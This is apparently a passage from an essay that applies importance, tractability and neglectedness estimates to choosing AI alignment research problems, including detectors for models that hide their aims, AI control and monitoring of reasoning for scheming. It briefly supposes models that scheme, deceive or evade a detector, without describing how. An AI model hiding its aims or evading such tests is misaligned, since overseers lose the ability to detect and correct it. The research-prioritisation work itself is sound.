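Estimating tractability from these signs depends on how well researchers can judge an idea before anyone tries it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They showed experts pairs of competing methods from conference papers, without the results, and asked which method had won on most of the benchmarks. Twenty-five experts in natural language processing judged 45 pairs on topics they knew, such as alignment and reasoning. Five experts judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority verdict was right on 48.9% of the pairs, slightly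 worse than chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their performance on the same pairs, which inflates the figure.

With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the experts may have had modest skill. They also didn't agree much. On average, an expert sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

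Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it access to older papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without that training, leading models of the time did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in pairs from public leaderboards. A small model trained on past results scored 77.1%, and GPT-5 without such training scored 61.1%. The main test in that study left out pairs with nearly equal results, which makes it easier than many real choices. Published papers also omit most of the ideas that failed.

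In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed 43 research ideas from proposal to result. They recruited a different researcher to carry out each idea, which took 103 hours on average. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model the other 24. Reviewers, who didn't know which were which, rated the ideas before the work began and the finished projects afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 10.

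| Average rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers preferred the AI's ideas at first. Once the ideas had been carried out, the human ideas scored higher, although with so few projects the final difference could be due to chance. The average effectiveness rating for human ideas held steady, but that doesn't mean reviewers could tell the good ones from the bad, because individual ratings can change without changing the average. In most cases, an idea's ratings before and after were only weakly correlated.

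The reviewers' comments suggest why. When reading a proposal, they often assumed the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. They almost never mentioned missing comparisons, high computing costs or narrow applicability until they had seen the experiments. A tractability score for an untested research plan is open to the same error, since people usually write plans as if every step will succeed.

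Newer models do better on narrower questions. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them how 288 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. It underestimated large changes in score, and its accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Half of the proposals aimed to make the score worse, which probably makes the direction easier to guess than in ordinary research, where people intend every change to help.

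Kanke's models also predicted better than a base rate whether pilots would pass. Their first choice was the pilot that the judges valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick, but the pilot that a model happened to write down first was the most valued about as often. Models can also be too generous. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 1,099 proposals from conference submissions to test whether models can spot unsound ones, and Kanke sums up the result as a strong bias towards approval.

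The test closest to alignment is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Experienced safety researchers discussed their disagreements, and the test kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. Even so, the estimated agreement among researchers was 77%, and Claude Fable 5 matched their preferences 60% of the time. The scores reflect researchers' preferences rather than experimental results, so the 77% doesn't measure how well researchers can predict which proposals will work.

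### Turning the evidence into a score

Most of these tests concern single ideas, which are compared by a numerical result. A tractability score covers a whole problem, including approaches nobody has thought of yet. Averaging over many ideas should cancel some of the errors, but forecasts about whole problems reach much further ahead, and there is rarely a clear result to check them against. People are probably not much better at forecasting whole problems than at judging single ideas.

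A sensible response is to move every score towards the average, and to move it further when guesses correlate less with the truth. Suppose a researcher scores problems on a logarithmic scale, and the guesses are as spread out as the true values. A problem that looks ten times more tractable than average should then count as five times more tractable if the correlation is 0.7, about what the best model achieved for Bansal and colleagues, but only 1.6 times if it is 0.2. Problem A looked twice as tractable as problem B. A correlation of 0.2 shrinks that factor to 1.15 and reduces A's overall advantage from a factor of 8 to 4.6, nearly all of it due to the headcount.

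Scorers should also state how sure they are. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences and got about 20% right. But they were right 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable, and 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. If alignment researchers can judge their own accuracy this well, unsure scores should be shrunk much more than confident ones. Adding scorers helps less, because it cancels random errors but not mistakes that most scorers share, such as assuming that an exciting method will work.

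A score can also become more accurate as work proceeds. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, participants saw each result before choosing the next experiment, and under those conditions Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. A researcher starting on problem A could likewise begin with a score near the average and write down which deceptive models a detector should catch after three months. If it catches none of them, the researcher should lower the score.

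## When nobody knows how hard the problem is

There is little evidence about how tractable some alignment problems are. Nobody knows whether a reliable test for hidden aims would take 200 researcher-years or 50,000, and no other problem is similar enough to narrow the range much. Cotton-Barratt worked out what someone in that position should believe about the chance of success. The resulting model is the main argument for the logarithmic assumption, and it also helps identify where the assumption fails.

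### A model of ignorance

In the model, each problem has a difficulty D, the amount of effort that solves it. The full benefit comes when effort reaches D, with none before or after. This suits questions that people need to answer only once, but not repetitive work such as proofreading, where timing a few pages is enough to estimate how long a book will take. Breaking a research question into parts rarely makes it that predictable, because a single part may contain nearly all the difficulty. A fixed D is a simplification, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, since researchers differ and some get lucky.

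Someone who doesn't know D even to the nearest factor of ten has little reason to think it lies between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years rather than between 1,000 and 10,000. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this degree of ignorance is that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing D. The simplest distribution is log-uniform, which gives every doubling between a lower limit x and an upper limit y the same probability.

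The probability density at difficulty D is then 1/(D ln(y/x)). The 1/D makes each doubling equally likely, and dividing by ln(y/x) makes the total probability 1. Adding up the density from x to z gives the chance that z units of effort are enough:

P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

One more unit of effort at z adds about 1/(z ln(y/x)).

Suppose x is 100 researcher-years and y is 100,000. Each tenfold range then has a 33% chance of containing D, which narrowly fails the 30% test. The chance that 1,000 researcher-years are enough is one in three. Each doubling of the work adds 10 percentage points to that chance. The researcher-year after the 1,000th adds about 0.014 points, and the one after the 10,000th adds a tenth as much.

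This is the logarithmic curve X = a log W again, but X is now the chance of a solution rather than the share completed. The constant a equals 1/ln(y/x), so within the limits tractability depends only on how wide the range is. The division by z, which is the neglectedness term, also comes from not knowing D rather than from observing research, so a person who learns more about D may have to give it up.

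### Updating after failure

The figure of 0.014% is the chance, judged before anyone starts, that the 1,001st researcher-year will be the one that solves the problem. Someone who has watched 1,000 researcher-years fail knows more, because D must be above 1,000. The remaining probability, ln(y/z)/ln(y/x), has to be scaled back up to 1. The chance that the next unit succeeds becomes

1 ÷ (z ln(y/z))

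which is about 0.022% in the example. It is half as high again as before, because a third of the probability has gone and the other two-thirds now account for everything. The calculation assumes that researchers would recognise a solution if they had one, and that failure teaches them nothing else.

The formula gives strange results near the upper limit. The chance of success per researcher-year falls until total effort reaches about 37,000 researcher-years, then rises. After 50,000 researcher-years without success, the next doubling of effort is certain to succeed. A long record of failure would then be a reason for optimism, but only because the model rules out any difficulty above 100,000 researcher-years.

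A Pareto distribution has no upper limit. It follows from more extreme ignorance. Someone with no idea of the scale of D should hold the same beliefs whether the unit is an hour or a century, and only a power law has that property. After z units without success, the chance that D exceeds some larger amount w is (z/w)^α, and the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z. Smaller values of the constant α make extreme difficulties more likely. The constant is hard to choose from first principles, though the record of solved problems might help. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find it easier to guess an upper limit on difficulty.

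Setting α to 0.217 makes the two models agree at 1,000 researcher-years. The Pareto model then gives every later doubling of effort a 14% chance of success, however many have failed. It also makes the average difficulty infinite, so anyone using it has to reason about the chance of success within a given amount of effort rather than the expected effort needed for a solution.

Both models assume that a solution exists, but some alignment problems may not have one. If the chance that a problem is solvable is p, the value of working on it is p times what it would be if it were known to be solvable. Failed effort should also lower p. If F is the chance that the effort so far would have solved a solvable problem, p becomes p(1 − F)/(1 − pF). If p starts at 80%, it falls to 73% after 1,000 failed researcher-years and 57% after 10,000. If p starts at 25%, it should fall to 10% only once F reaches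 two thirds.

The table gives the chance, in millionths, that the next researcher-year brings the solution.

| Failed researcher-years | Log-uniform | Pareto | Log-uniform, starting 80% sure it is solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 217 | 217 | 158 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 22 | 25 |
| 50,000 | 29 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 90,000 | 105 | 2.4 | 6.1 |

Up to 10,000 researcher-years, the three versions stay within about a factor of two of each other, which is small compared with the other errors in an ITN estimate. At 90,000, the highest is more than forty times the lowest. Most alignment questions have received so little work that the choice of model matters little, but allowing for the possibility that a problem is impossible takes little extra effort and removes most of the odd optimism at high numbers of researcher-years.

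All three versions also assign some chance of success to the next day of work, even when everyone in the field can see that no solution is near. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of fusion power, which an extra $100 will certainly not deliver today. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because an extra researcher-year now still counts towards the total in ten years' time, when success may be plausible. So the z in the formula should usually be the effort that will have accumulated by then, rather than the effort so far.

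### Best guesses about difficulty

Many alignment problems have a deadline, such as the first deployment of a model dangerous enough to need the solution. Suppose the rest of the world will put 3,000 researcher-years into the problem by then. This status-quo effort happens whether or not a new programme starts, and the programme would add 500 researcher-years. The midpoint of the log-uniform range is about 3,200, and D is as likely to be above it as below.

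It is tempting to take 3,200 as the difficulty. The world would then fail without the programme and succeed with it, so the programme would deserve credit for the entire value of a solution. But raising effort from z₀ to z₁ increases the chance of success by only

ln(z₁/z₀) ÷ ln(y/x)

which is 2.2% here. There is a 49% chance that the others succeed without the programme, and a 49% chance that even 3,500 researcher-years are too few. The best guess overstated the programme's value 45 times.

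The formula also shows that the programme is less likely to be decisive when uncertainty is wider. If researchers knew the difficulty to within a factor of two either way, the programme would have an 11% chance of being decisive. If the range covered a factor of a million instead of a thousand, the chance would be 1.1%. Few people would make the error this blatantly, but a milder version is common in arguments that the world is slightly off track on some problem and that one concerted push would fix it.

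A small chance of being decisive can still justify the work. If solving the problem would cut extinction risk by 2 percentage points, as with problem A, the programme cuts it by an expected 0.045 points. With 8 billion people alive, 500 researcher-years would save an expected 3.6 million lives.

Best guesses can also make a project look worse than it is. The average difficulty in the same example is about 14,500 researcher-years, because a few very hard possibilities pull it up. An analyst who used the average would conclude that 3,500 researcher-years had no chance of solving the problem and that the programme was worth nothing, even though another reasonable summary of the same beliefs gives the programme full value.

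Wider uncertainty lowers the value of extra work when the status-quo effort already falls inside the plausible range, but it can raise that value when the effort falls short of the range. If researchers thought the difficulty lay between 10,000 and 100,000, a programme that ended at 3,500 would have no chance. If they widened the range to between 1,000 and 1,000,000, the midpoint would stay the same, but the programme's chance would rise from zero to 2.2%. People who consider a problem far too hard for the time available should therefore ask how sure they are, since most of the value of trying comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

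Another reply is that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often brings the solution forward, rather than turning failure into success. If D is known to be 10,000 and the world supplies 500 researcher-years a year, an extra 500 brings the solution a year sooner. The value of the extra work then depends on the benefit of having the solution earlier, and it varies smoothly with the amount of work even though the difficulty is known. This reasoning fails if the deadline is fixed and known, because a solution that arrives a year earlier but still late is worth nothing. But alignment researchers don't know their deadlines. If there is a 4% chance that the deadline falls in the year gained, finishing a year earlier adds 4 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time.

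### A hundredfold range of tractability

The model concerns one problem at a time, but researchers need to compare several. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that tractability varies much less between problems than people assume. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of effort. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. According to the article, most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that, including establishing a Mars colony and proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected.

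Most problems would then lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, whereas the 80,000 Hours scoring system allows solvability to vary by a factor of 10,000. If the narrower range is right, someone who concedes that one problem is 300 times larger than another can't easily cancel the difference by suggesting that the larger one might be 100 times less tractable.

The log-uniform model supports the lower end of this range. A tractability of 1% per doubling means the plausible difficulties span 100 doublings, a factor of about 10³⁰. Even if the easiest possibility were one hour of work, the hardest would be more than humanity could do before the sun burns out. Nobody is that uncertain about a problem they believe to be solvable. A score far below 1% must therefore rest on another belief, for example that the effort so far is well short of the lowest plausible difficulty, or that no solution exists.

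These beliefs closely match the article's exceptions, which are problems with no solution in theory, problems with no plan of attack, and problems where the next doubling is unusually unproductive. A commenter gave the COVID-19 vaccine as an example of an unproductive doubling. When the virus emerged, going from $1 million to $2 million had no real chance of vaccinating billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion did. Logarithmic returns are an assumption for when nobody knows how hard a problem is, and here the costs of distribution were known well enough to set it aside.

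Another commenter asked whether the article assumed its own conclusion, and it partly does. Logarithmic returns imply that a problem's tractability stays the same as more people work on it, but not that two problems have similar tractability. The article bases that similarity on the judgement that a thousandfold increase in effort would give almost any solvable problem a better than 10% chance of being solved. The argument for the lower end of the range depends on this judgement, which is plausible.

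A different objection uses the identity behind the framework. If two problems have the same importance and the same marginal value, but one receives a thousandth of the effort, that one must be a thousandth as tractable to keep the products equal. The commenter who raised this suggested that such pairs are rare because the world seldom underfunds very good opportunities so badly, and because the things people call problems tend to be similar in size. The second reason is weak in alignment, where a "problem" can be anything from the whole field to a question one person could settle in a month.

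People may also define problems so that their tractability falls in the middle of the range. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, and almost everyone defines global undernourishment as the problem of feeding them, rather than as a larger problem that is more than 90% solved. This makes each extra meal a larger share of the problem and so raises its tractability. The hundredfold range may therefore partly reflect how people define problems rather than how hard they are.

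The argument is least reliable for questions that almost nobody works on. One commenter had investigated adaptation to extreme heat for a funder and found no organisations to fund. Doubling a budget of zero adds no money, and the first funding has to be spent on building teams before anyone can produce results. Many narrow alignment questions similarly lack experienced supervisors and shared code, so the first researcher may make little progress on the question itself.

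A commenter tried to counter the claim by listing how long a single high-school student would need for various mathematical tasks, from about 10 hours to square an 18-digit number by hand to 100,000 hours or more for a result far ahead of its time. They estimated that alignment had already received about 100,000 hours without any consensus on a solution. The list spans a factor of 10,000, or about 100 without its extremes. But it measures total difficulty, whereas the claim is about the chance that the next doubling of work solves a problem. Two problems can differ 10,000-fold in the work they require and still have the same chance of being solved by the next doubling, if people have already put far more work into the harder one.

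### What the Riemann proof adds

The Riemann hypothesis was the article's example of a very hard problem that would probably yield to a thousand times the resources. It concerns the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers, and had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Several independent programs had checked it, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement.

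The article used this example four years before the proof, so nobody can say it was chosen because a solution was imminent. The proof confirms the article's assumption that people could solve the problem with a feasible amount of effort. It doesn't show how many doublings of effort that took, because neither the starting effort nor the added effort is known.

The starting effort is unclear because it depends on which work counts. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported in May that hardly anyone was trying to solve the problem. But the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to a mathematician quoted in press coverage that *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises. A thousandfold increase might be modest if only direct attempts count, but it would be enormous if all that number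 theory counts too. The added effort is also unclear, because Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing power the work used, as Grey Enlightenment (2026) notes in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis...*. Even with that figure, somebody would have to decide how many hours of a mathematician's work an hour of Claude's is worth.

The months before the proof show how little a failed attempt may reveal. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis and had found a related result instead. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. In the log-uniform model, a failure rules out only difficulties below the effort spent, so an attempt that is small compared with the effort that follows should hardly change anyone's mind.

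Forecasters did much worse on the date. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecast on Metaculus was about 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about 2050. These errors don't prove that the problem was unusually tractable, because the date of a solution depends on both the chance of success per doubling of effort and how fast effort doubles. Ten doublings take fifty years if effort doubles every five years, but ten months if it doubles every month. The forecasters may have judged the difficulty reasonably but underestimated how fast effort would grow.

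The proof also gives a reason to doubt that a problem's difficulty is fixed. Mowshowitz describes Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof. It begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. A result from elsewhere can reduce the work that remains, so D may fall whether or not a team is working on the problem.

One case can't establish a range. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which makes it less likely that the Riemann hypothesis case was a fluke. But we can't calculate a success rate from a list of solved problems, because it leaves out those that received similar effort and stayed open.

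It is also unclear how far the lesson extends to alignment. The hypothesis had an exact statement, and dozens of people could check the answer within a day. A proposed test for hidden aims has neither advantage, so researchers could pass D without noticing, or announce a solution that fails on the first model capable of evading it. The rule for updating after failure assumes that they make neither mistake.

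### When evidence should replace the prior

The model gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns from research on a problem that nobody understands, which the framework had lacked. It represents ignorance of the problem's difficulty as a prior, the belief a person holds before seeing evidence about that particular problem. Such evidence should override the prior when it arrives.

Suppose engineers find a slow method that is certain to work after 100,000 researcher-years, and there is a 60% chance that a quicker one exists. Each of the first nine doublings of effort from 100 researcher-years is then worth about 6 percentage points, instead of the 10 given by the logarithmic formula, while the last is worth about 46. An analyst who kept using the formula would overrate the early doublings and badly underrate the last one. If the problem is instead known to require some fixed amount of work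 before any progress is possible, the first doublings may achieve nothing.

The prior is more dependable for a whole research area than for a single question. If an area contains 300 questions with difficulties spread evenly over the same thousandfold range, and each receives the same effort, every doubling of effort solves about 30 of them. The actual returns are then logarithmic, not just the expected returns. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts this for fields made up of many dissimilar problems and cites data on drug approvals and the history of research as support. Several other curves with diminishing returns would probably fit such data too. Researchers can at least check the prediction for an area. If a doubling solved 3 questions instead of 30, they should lower their estimate for the rest.

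For a single question without such a record, the prior is a reason to distrust small differences in tractability. In the log-uniform model, problem A's score of 10% per doubling means that its plausible difficulties span a factor of about a thousand, while problem B's 5% means a factor of about a million. Few researchers could defend that distinction, so they should give both problems the same tractability unless they have specific evidence of a difference.

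## Measuring neglectedness

Problem A's advantage over problem B came mostly from having 50 researchers rather than 500. Estimates of neglectedness depend on whether analysts count people, papers or money, and on where they draw the problem's boundary. For some alignment problems, these choices change the estimate more than tenfold, even though a headcount seems easier to check than importance or tractability because analysts can look up the researchers.

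### People, papers and money

The natural unit of effort is the resource the analyst plans to add, so a researcher choosing a topic should count researchers and a donor should count dollars. Suppose ten theorists work on one problem at a cost of $2 million a year, and ten engineers work on another at the same cost but also use $3 million of computing power a year. The two problems are equally neglected for a researcher, but the first is 2.5 times as neglected for a donor. If the engineers already have to wait for computing power, the researcher should count computing power too, because an eleventh engineer would add little.

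Most published counts cover staff and papers, which are easier to find than budgets. Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025* sorts about 800 links, mostly papers and blog posts from the year to November 2025, into research agendas, and estimates the number of full-time staff working on many of those agendas. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and according to their *Methodology* page they used only public information and did not collate funding figures. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts staff by organisation instead, and finds about 600 people in technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) is the newest count of papers. It uses language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and finds that about 2,200 were safety papers.

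The table compares three areas. Control is research on getting useful work from models that may be acting against their developers, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how agents reason and decide.

| | Interpretability | Control | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2020–2025 | 761 | 2 | 37 |
| Papers and posts, year to November 2025 | 202 | 22 | 10 |
| Staff by organisation, 2025 | 122 | 11 | 8 |

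Interpretability is 15 to 21 times the size of agent foundations, whether measured by staff, by papers and posts, or by conference papers. It is about ten times the size of control by staff or by papers and posts, but 380 times its size by conference papers. Silva's conference count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, so it captures much of the work on interpretability and almost none of the work on control. A partial count is good enough for comparing two problems only if it captures a similar share of the work on each.

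The staff count puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 safety staff it attributes to Anthropic count towards interpretability and none towards control, though Anthropic works on both. It also lists one organisation twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

Shares of a growing field can also mislead. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the total rose from 34 safety papers to 1,282, so the number on agent foundations went from about 6 to about 8. Silva describes the topic as having almost disappeared, but the formula uses the amount of effort, which hardly changed.

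### Interpretability, narrow and broad

Interpretability can mean trying to reverse-engineer a model by finding its working parts and showing what each one computes. The *Shallow Review* lists 33 outputs on this and estimates that 100 to 200 people work on it. Interpretability can also mean any safety research that looks inside a model, including methods that steer its behaviour, detect lies or trace an answer back to the training data. The review lists 14 agendas of this kind, with 202 outputs in total and staff estimates that add up to roughly 380 to 930.

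The broad count therefore includes about six times as many outputs and about four times as many staff as the narrow one. The true ratios are probably somewhat lower, since the same person or paper can appear under several agendas.

The boundary also moves over time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges researchers who study models' mechanisms to work on other safety problems where their skills transfer well. If many do, the narrow count will fall even though nobody has left the field.

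### Past and future work

For a question that people need to answer only once, effort includes all the work done on it so far. Multiplying each organisation's staff by its age, using the founding dates in the staff analysis, gives a rough total of about 280 researcher-years for interpretability and 270 for agent foundations. Agent foundations is therefore about as neglected as interpretability when measured by accumulated work, although it is fifteen times as neglected when measured by current staff.

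Nearly all past work on agent foundations came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. The analysis lists ten MIRI researchers on agent foundations from 2000 until 2024, when MIRI switched to advocacy. MIRI surely didn't employ ten theorists throughout that period. But even if the true total for agent foundations is half as large, its advantage in neglectedness is only twofold.

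Growth rates matter too. If staff grows at a steady yearly rate g, the accumulated work equals the current staff divided by ln(1 + g). Suppose two problems each have 50 researchers today. Staff on the older problem has grown by 21% a year, the rate for technical safety as a whole, while staff on the newer one has doubled every year.

| Accumulated researcher-years | Older problem | Newer problem |
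|---|---|---|
| Today | 260 | 70 |
| In five years, at the same growth rates | 680 | 2,300 |

The newer problem is 3.6 times as neglected today, but in five years the older one will be 3.4 times as neglected. As with the fusion example, someone whose work will pay off in five years should use the later figures. Few areas keep doubling for that long, but new agendas can attract people quickly. Safety fellowships alone expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, several times the number of technical staff a year earlier. A full forecast would also include future work by companies and AI systems.

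### Matching the effort to the problem

The classifier example combined the importance of a wide problem with the effort on a narrow one. Published counts show how large this error can be for problem A, detecting models that hide their aims. The *Shallow Review* project counts 10 to 50 people working on detectors for lies and deception. Adding the agendas that test models for scheming or deception, or monitor their written reasoning for signs of it, brings the total to between 80 and 290, if nobody works on more than one. The midpoints of these ranges are 30 and 185, so counting only the people working on detectors would overrate that work by a factor of about six.

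The analyst can correct this by counting all 185 people, or by keeping the 30 and reducing importance to the part of the danger that detectors could remove. The second takes more work but can reveal a real opportunity. If detectors could remove 30% of the danger but have only 16% of the staff, then with equal tractability, one more person working on them would do nearly twice as much good as the calculation for the whole problem suggests.

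The opposite mismatch is also common, as when people dismiss a research question because AI safety, or interpretability, has become crowded. This compares the effort on a wide area with the importance of a narrow question, which makes the question look worse than it is. Work on the rest of the area should count as effort on the question only to the extent that it helps answer it.

### Work outside the safety community

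That qualification is hard to apply to academics who don't think of themselves as safety researchers. In 2020, Gavin Leech argued that these academics contributed a lot to AI safety, and that claims that the field was neglected usually left their work out. The safety community that had grown out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, was small even compared with a single academic subfield. Leech also argued that ordinary AI research overlaps with near-term safety work, which in turn overlaps with the work needed for much more powerful systems.

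Leech used headcounts and guesses about these overlaps to estimate the size of the contribution, which looked large even after an 80% discount on work from outside the community. With that discount, five outsiders count as one dedicated researcher. If there were 100 dedicated researchers and 1,000 outsiders, the outsiders would supply two thirds of the effective effort.

One commenter estimated that the dedicated community had done about 70% of the useful work, which in this example would require a discount of about 96%. The commenter thought that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else rarely help with its core problems. Another commenter was unsure whether ignorance of the larger danger makes research on a relevant topic 10% or 98% less useful. Across that range, the 1,000 outsiders are equivalent to between 20 and 900 dedicated researchers. Leech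 later conceded that the numbers were probably wrong but stood by the argument, and asked for any measure of useful output that could replace headcounts.

Newer data improve the estimate of the headcount but not of the discount. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They found 2,874 papers on safety alone and 9,634 authors who had published only on safety, sixteen times the 600 staff at safety organisations. However, 87% of those authors had written just one such paper, leaving 1,233 with two or more.

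Their definition of safety is also broad and includes making ordinary models robust. Silva compared the two classifications and found that only 27% of the papers Roytburg and Miller called safety counted as safety under the narrower definition. If the same share applied to authors, about 340 of the 1,233 would remain, some of whom work at the organisations already counted. Leech's claim therefore holds easily under the broad definition but is doubtful under the narrow one. Leaving out academics would badly distort a count of researchers working on adversarial robustness, but would probably make little difference to a count for control.

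The staff analysis leaves out many company engineers as well as academics. The *Shallow Review* estimates that "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models through further training, has more than 500 staff "in some sense", most of them in companies' training teams. That is nearly as many as the staff analysis finds in all of technical safety, so counting them could almost double the size of the field.

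Another reply to Leech was that nearly every cause receives indirect help, and if analysts undercount all problems by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and allows for the rest by lowering its estimate of tractability. Suppose 100 people work on a problem directly and outsiders add the equivalent of 200. Doubling the direct effort raises the total from 300 to 400, which is only about 0.4 of a doubling, so a tractability of 10% should fall to about 4%. The method works if the analyst remembers to make this adjustment. Leech answered that the absolute amount of outside work matters anyway, because safety researchers need to know whether thousands of capable people are about to join them.

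### Is low effort a good sign?

Some critics would drop neglectedness because they see it as a rough proxy for the value of one more unit of work, which people can often estimate directly by looking at the available projects. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, so science as a whole is hardly neglected. But a funder who rejected science for that reason would have missed the work on computational protein design that Open Philanthropy's science programme supported, which later won a Nobel Prize.

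Defenders reply that every neglected field is part of a crowded one, and that protein design was a neglected field that succeeded. This reply is fair, but it makes neglectedness depend on where the analyst draws the field's boundary.

Critics also worry that hidden barriers may have already driven capable people away from a neglected problem. Suppose one problem has 5 researchers and another has 50. If they are equally important and tractable, a newcomer adds ten times as much value by working on the first. But if there is a 60% chance that others abandoned the first problem for good reason, and its tractability in that case is a tenth of what was assumed, its expected advantage falls from 10 to 4.6. Having fewer researchers still counts in the first problem's favor, but less than the formula suggests. If good reason for abandonment meant the problem was hopeless, the chance of this would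 have to reach 90% before the advantage disappeared.

Counting past work helps distinguish abandoned questions from ones nobody has tried. If only current researchers are counted, an abandoned question can look untouched, as agent foundations nearly does, despite a long history of work. But a count of past work can't show why researchers left. They may have run out of ideas, lost their funding, or changed their minds about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

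The best argument for keeping neglectedness as a factor is that it is quick to check. A researcher with 200 possible questions can't study each one in depth, but can spend an hour on each finding out who already works on it, then examine the 20 most promising. This also helps the researcher avoid projects that somebody else would have done anyway. Once the researcher has a specific project in mind, a direct estimate of what it would achieve should replace the count of people working on it. Researchers who screen questions this way should also check that they mean the same thing by "neglect", since the researcher Andrew Critch uses the word for how far progress lags behind need.

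### AE Studio's neglected approaches

The software consultancy AE Studio based a research programme on neglectedness. The company had been using its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces. It turned to alignment because it came to expect powerful AI sooner than it once had. Its staff suspected that the popular research agendas covered only a small part of the possible approaches, and proposed to try many of the others.

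They published ten ideas and invited outsiders to suggest more. One was to study how the brain produces empathy and altruism and to build similar mechanisms into AI. Others included training models on signals from people's brains, using advanced AI to develop brain implants for alignment researchers, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. They also suggested why others had overlooked the empathy idea. Alignment researchers tend to come from mathematics and computer science, and some may assume that learning from the brain means expecting AI to resemble it. This explanation makes it less likely that capable people had already tried the idea and given up.

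AE Studio supported the strategy with a short calculation. If there are n unexplored approaches, and each has an independent chance p of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 approaches at 1% each, that comes to 63%. With 1,000, it is over 99%.

These figures cover all the approaches, but a company can pursue only some of them. If it pursues ten, each with a 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is, and the researchers would still have to make it work. The chances are also unlikely to be independent. If there is a 50% chance that all 100 approaches are useless, and otherwise each has a 2% chance of being crucial, the average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls from 63% to 43%. The formula would give the same results for 100 popular approaches, so the case for neglected ones also depends on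 the claim that nobody else would pursue them in time.

*The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, the review's entry on the programme, estimates its staff at 15 and lists three outputs for the year to November 2025. The first grew out of the work on empathy and altruism and concerns "self-other overlap", getting a model to represent itself and others in similar ways in the hope of making it more honest. The second proposes describing the internal workings of language models in terms borrowed from physics, and the third studies when models report having subjective experiences. The programme has turned at least one of its original ideas into research, but three outputs are too few to show whether neglected approaches succeed more often than popular ones.

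Even the list of outputs needed correcting. A commenter on the *Shallow Review* complained that the entry linked to the right papers under made-up titles, apparently written by a language model, and cited a critique that didn't exist. A few such errors could substantially change the count for an agenda with three outputs.

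## Problems that companies will solve for commercial reasons

A count of the people working on a problem today leaves out the work that companies will do later because it is profitable. If a company would have solved the problem in time anyway, a researcher who solves it may change very little. Analysts account for this with the counterfactual discount, which reduces a project's value for the chance that others will succeed without it.

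### Deriving the discount

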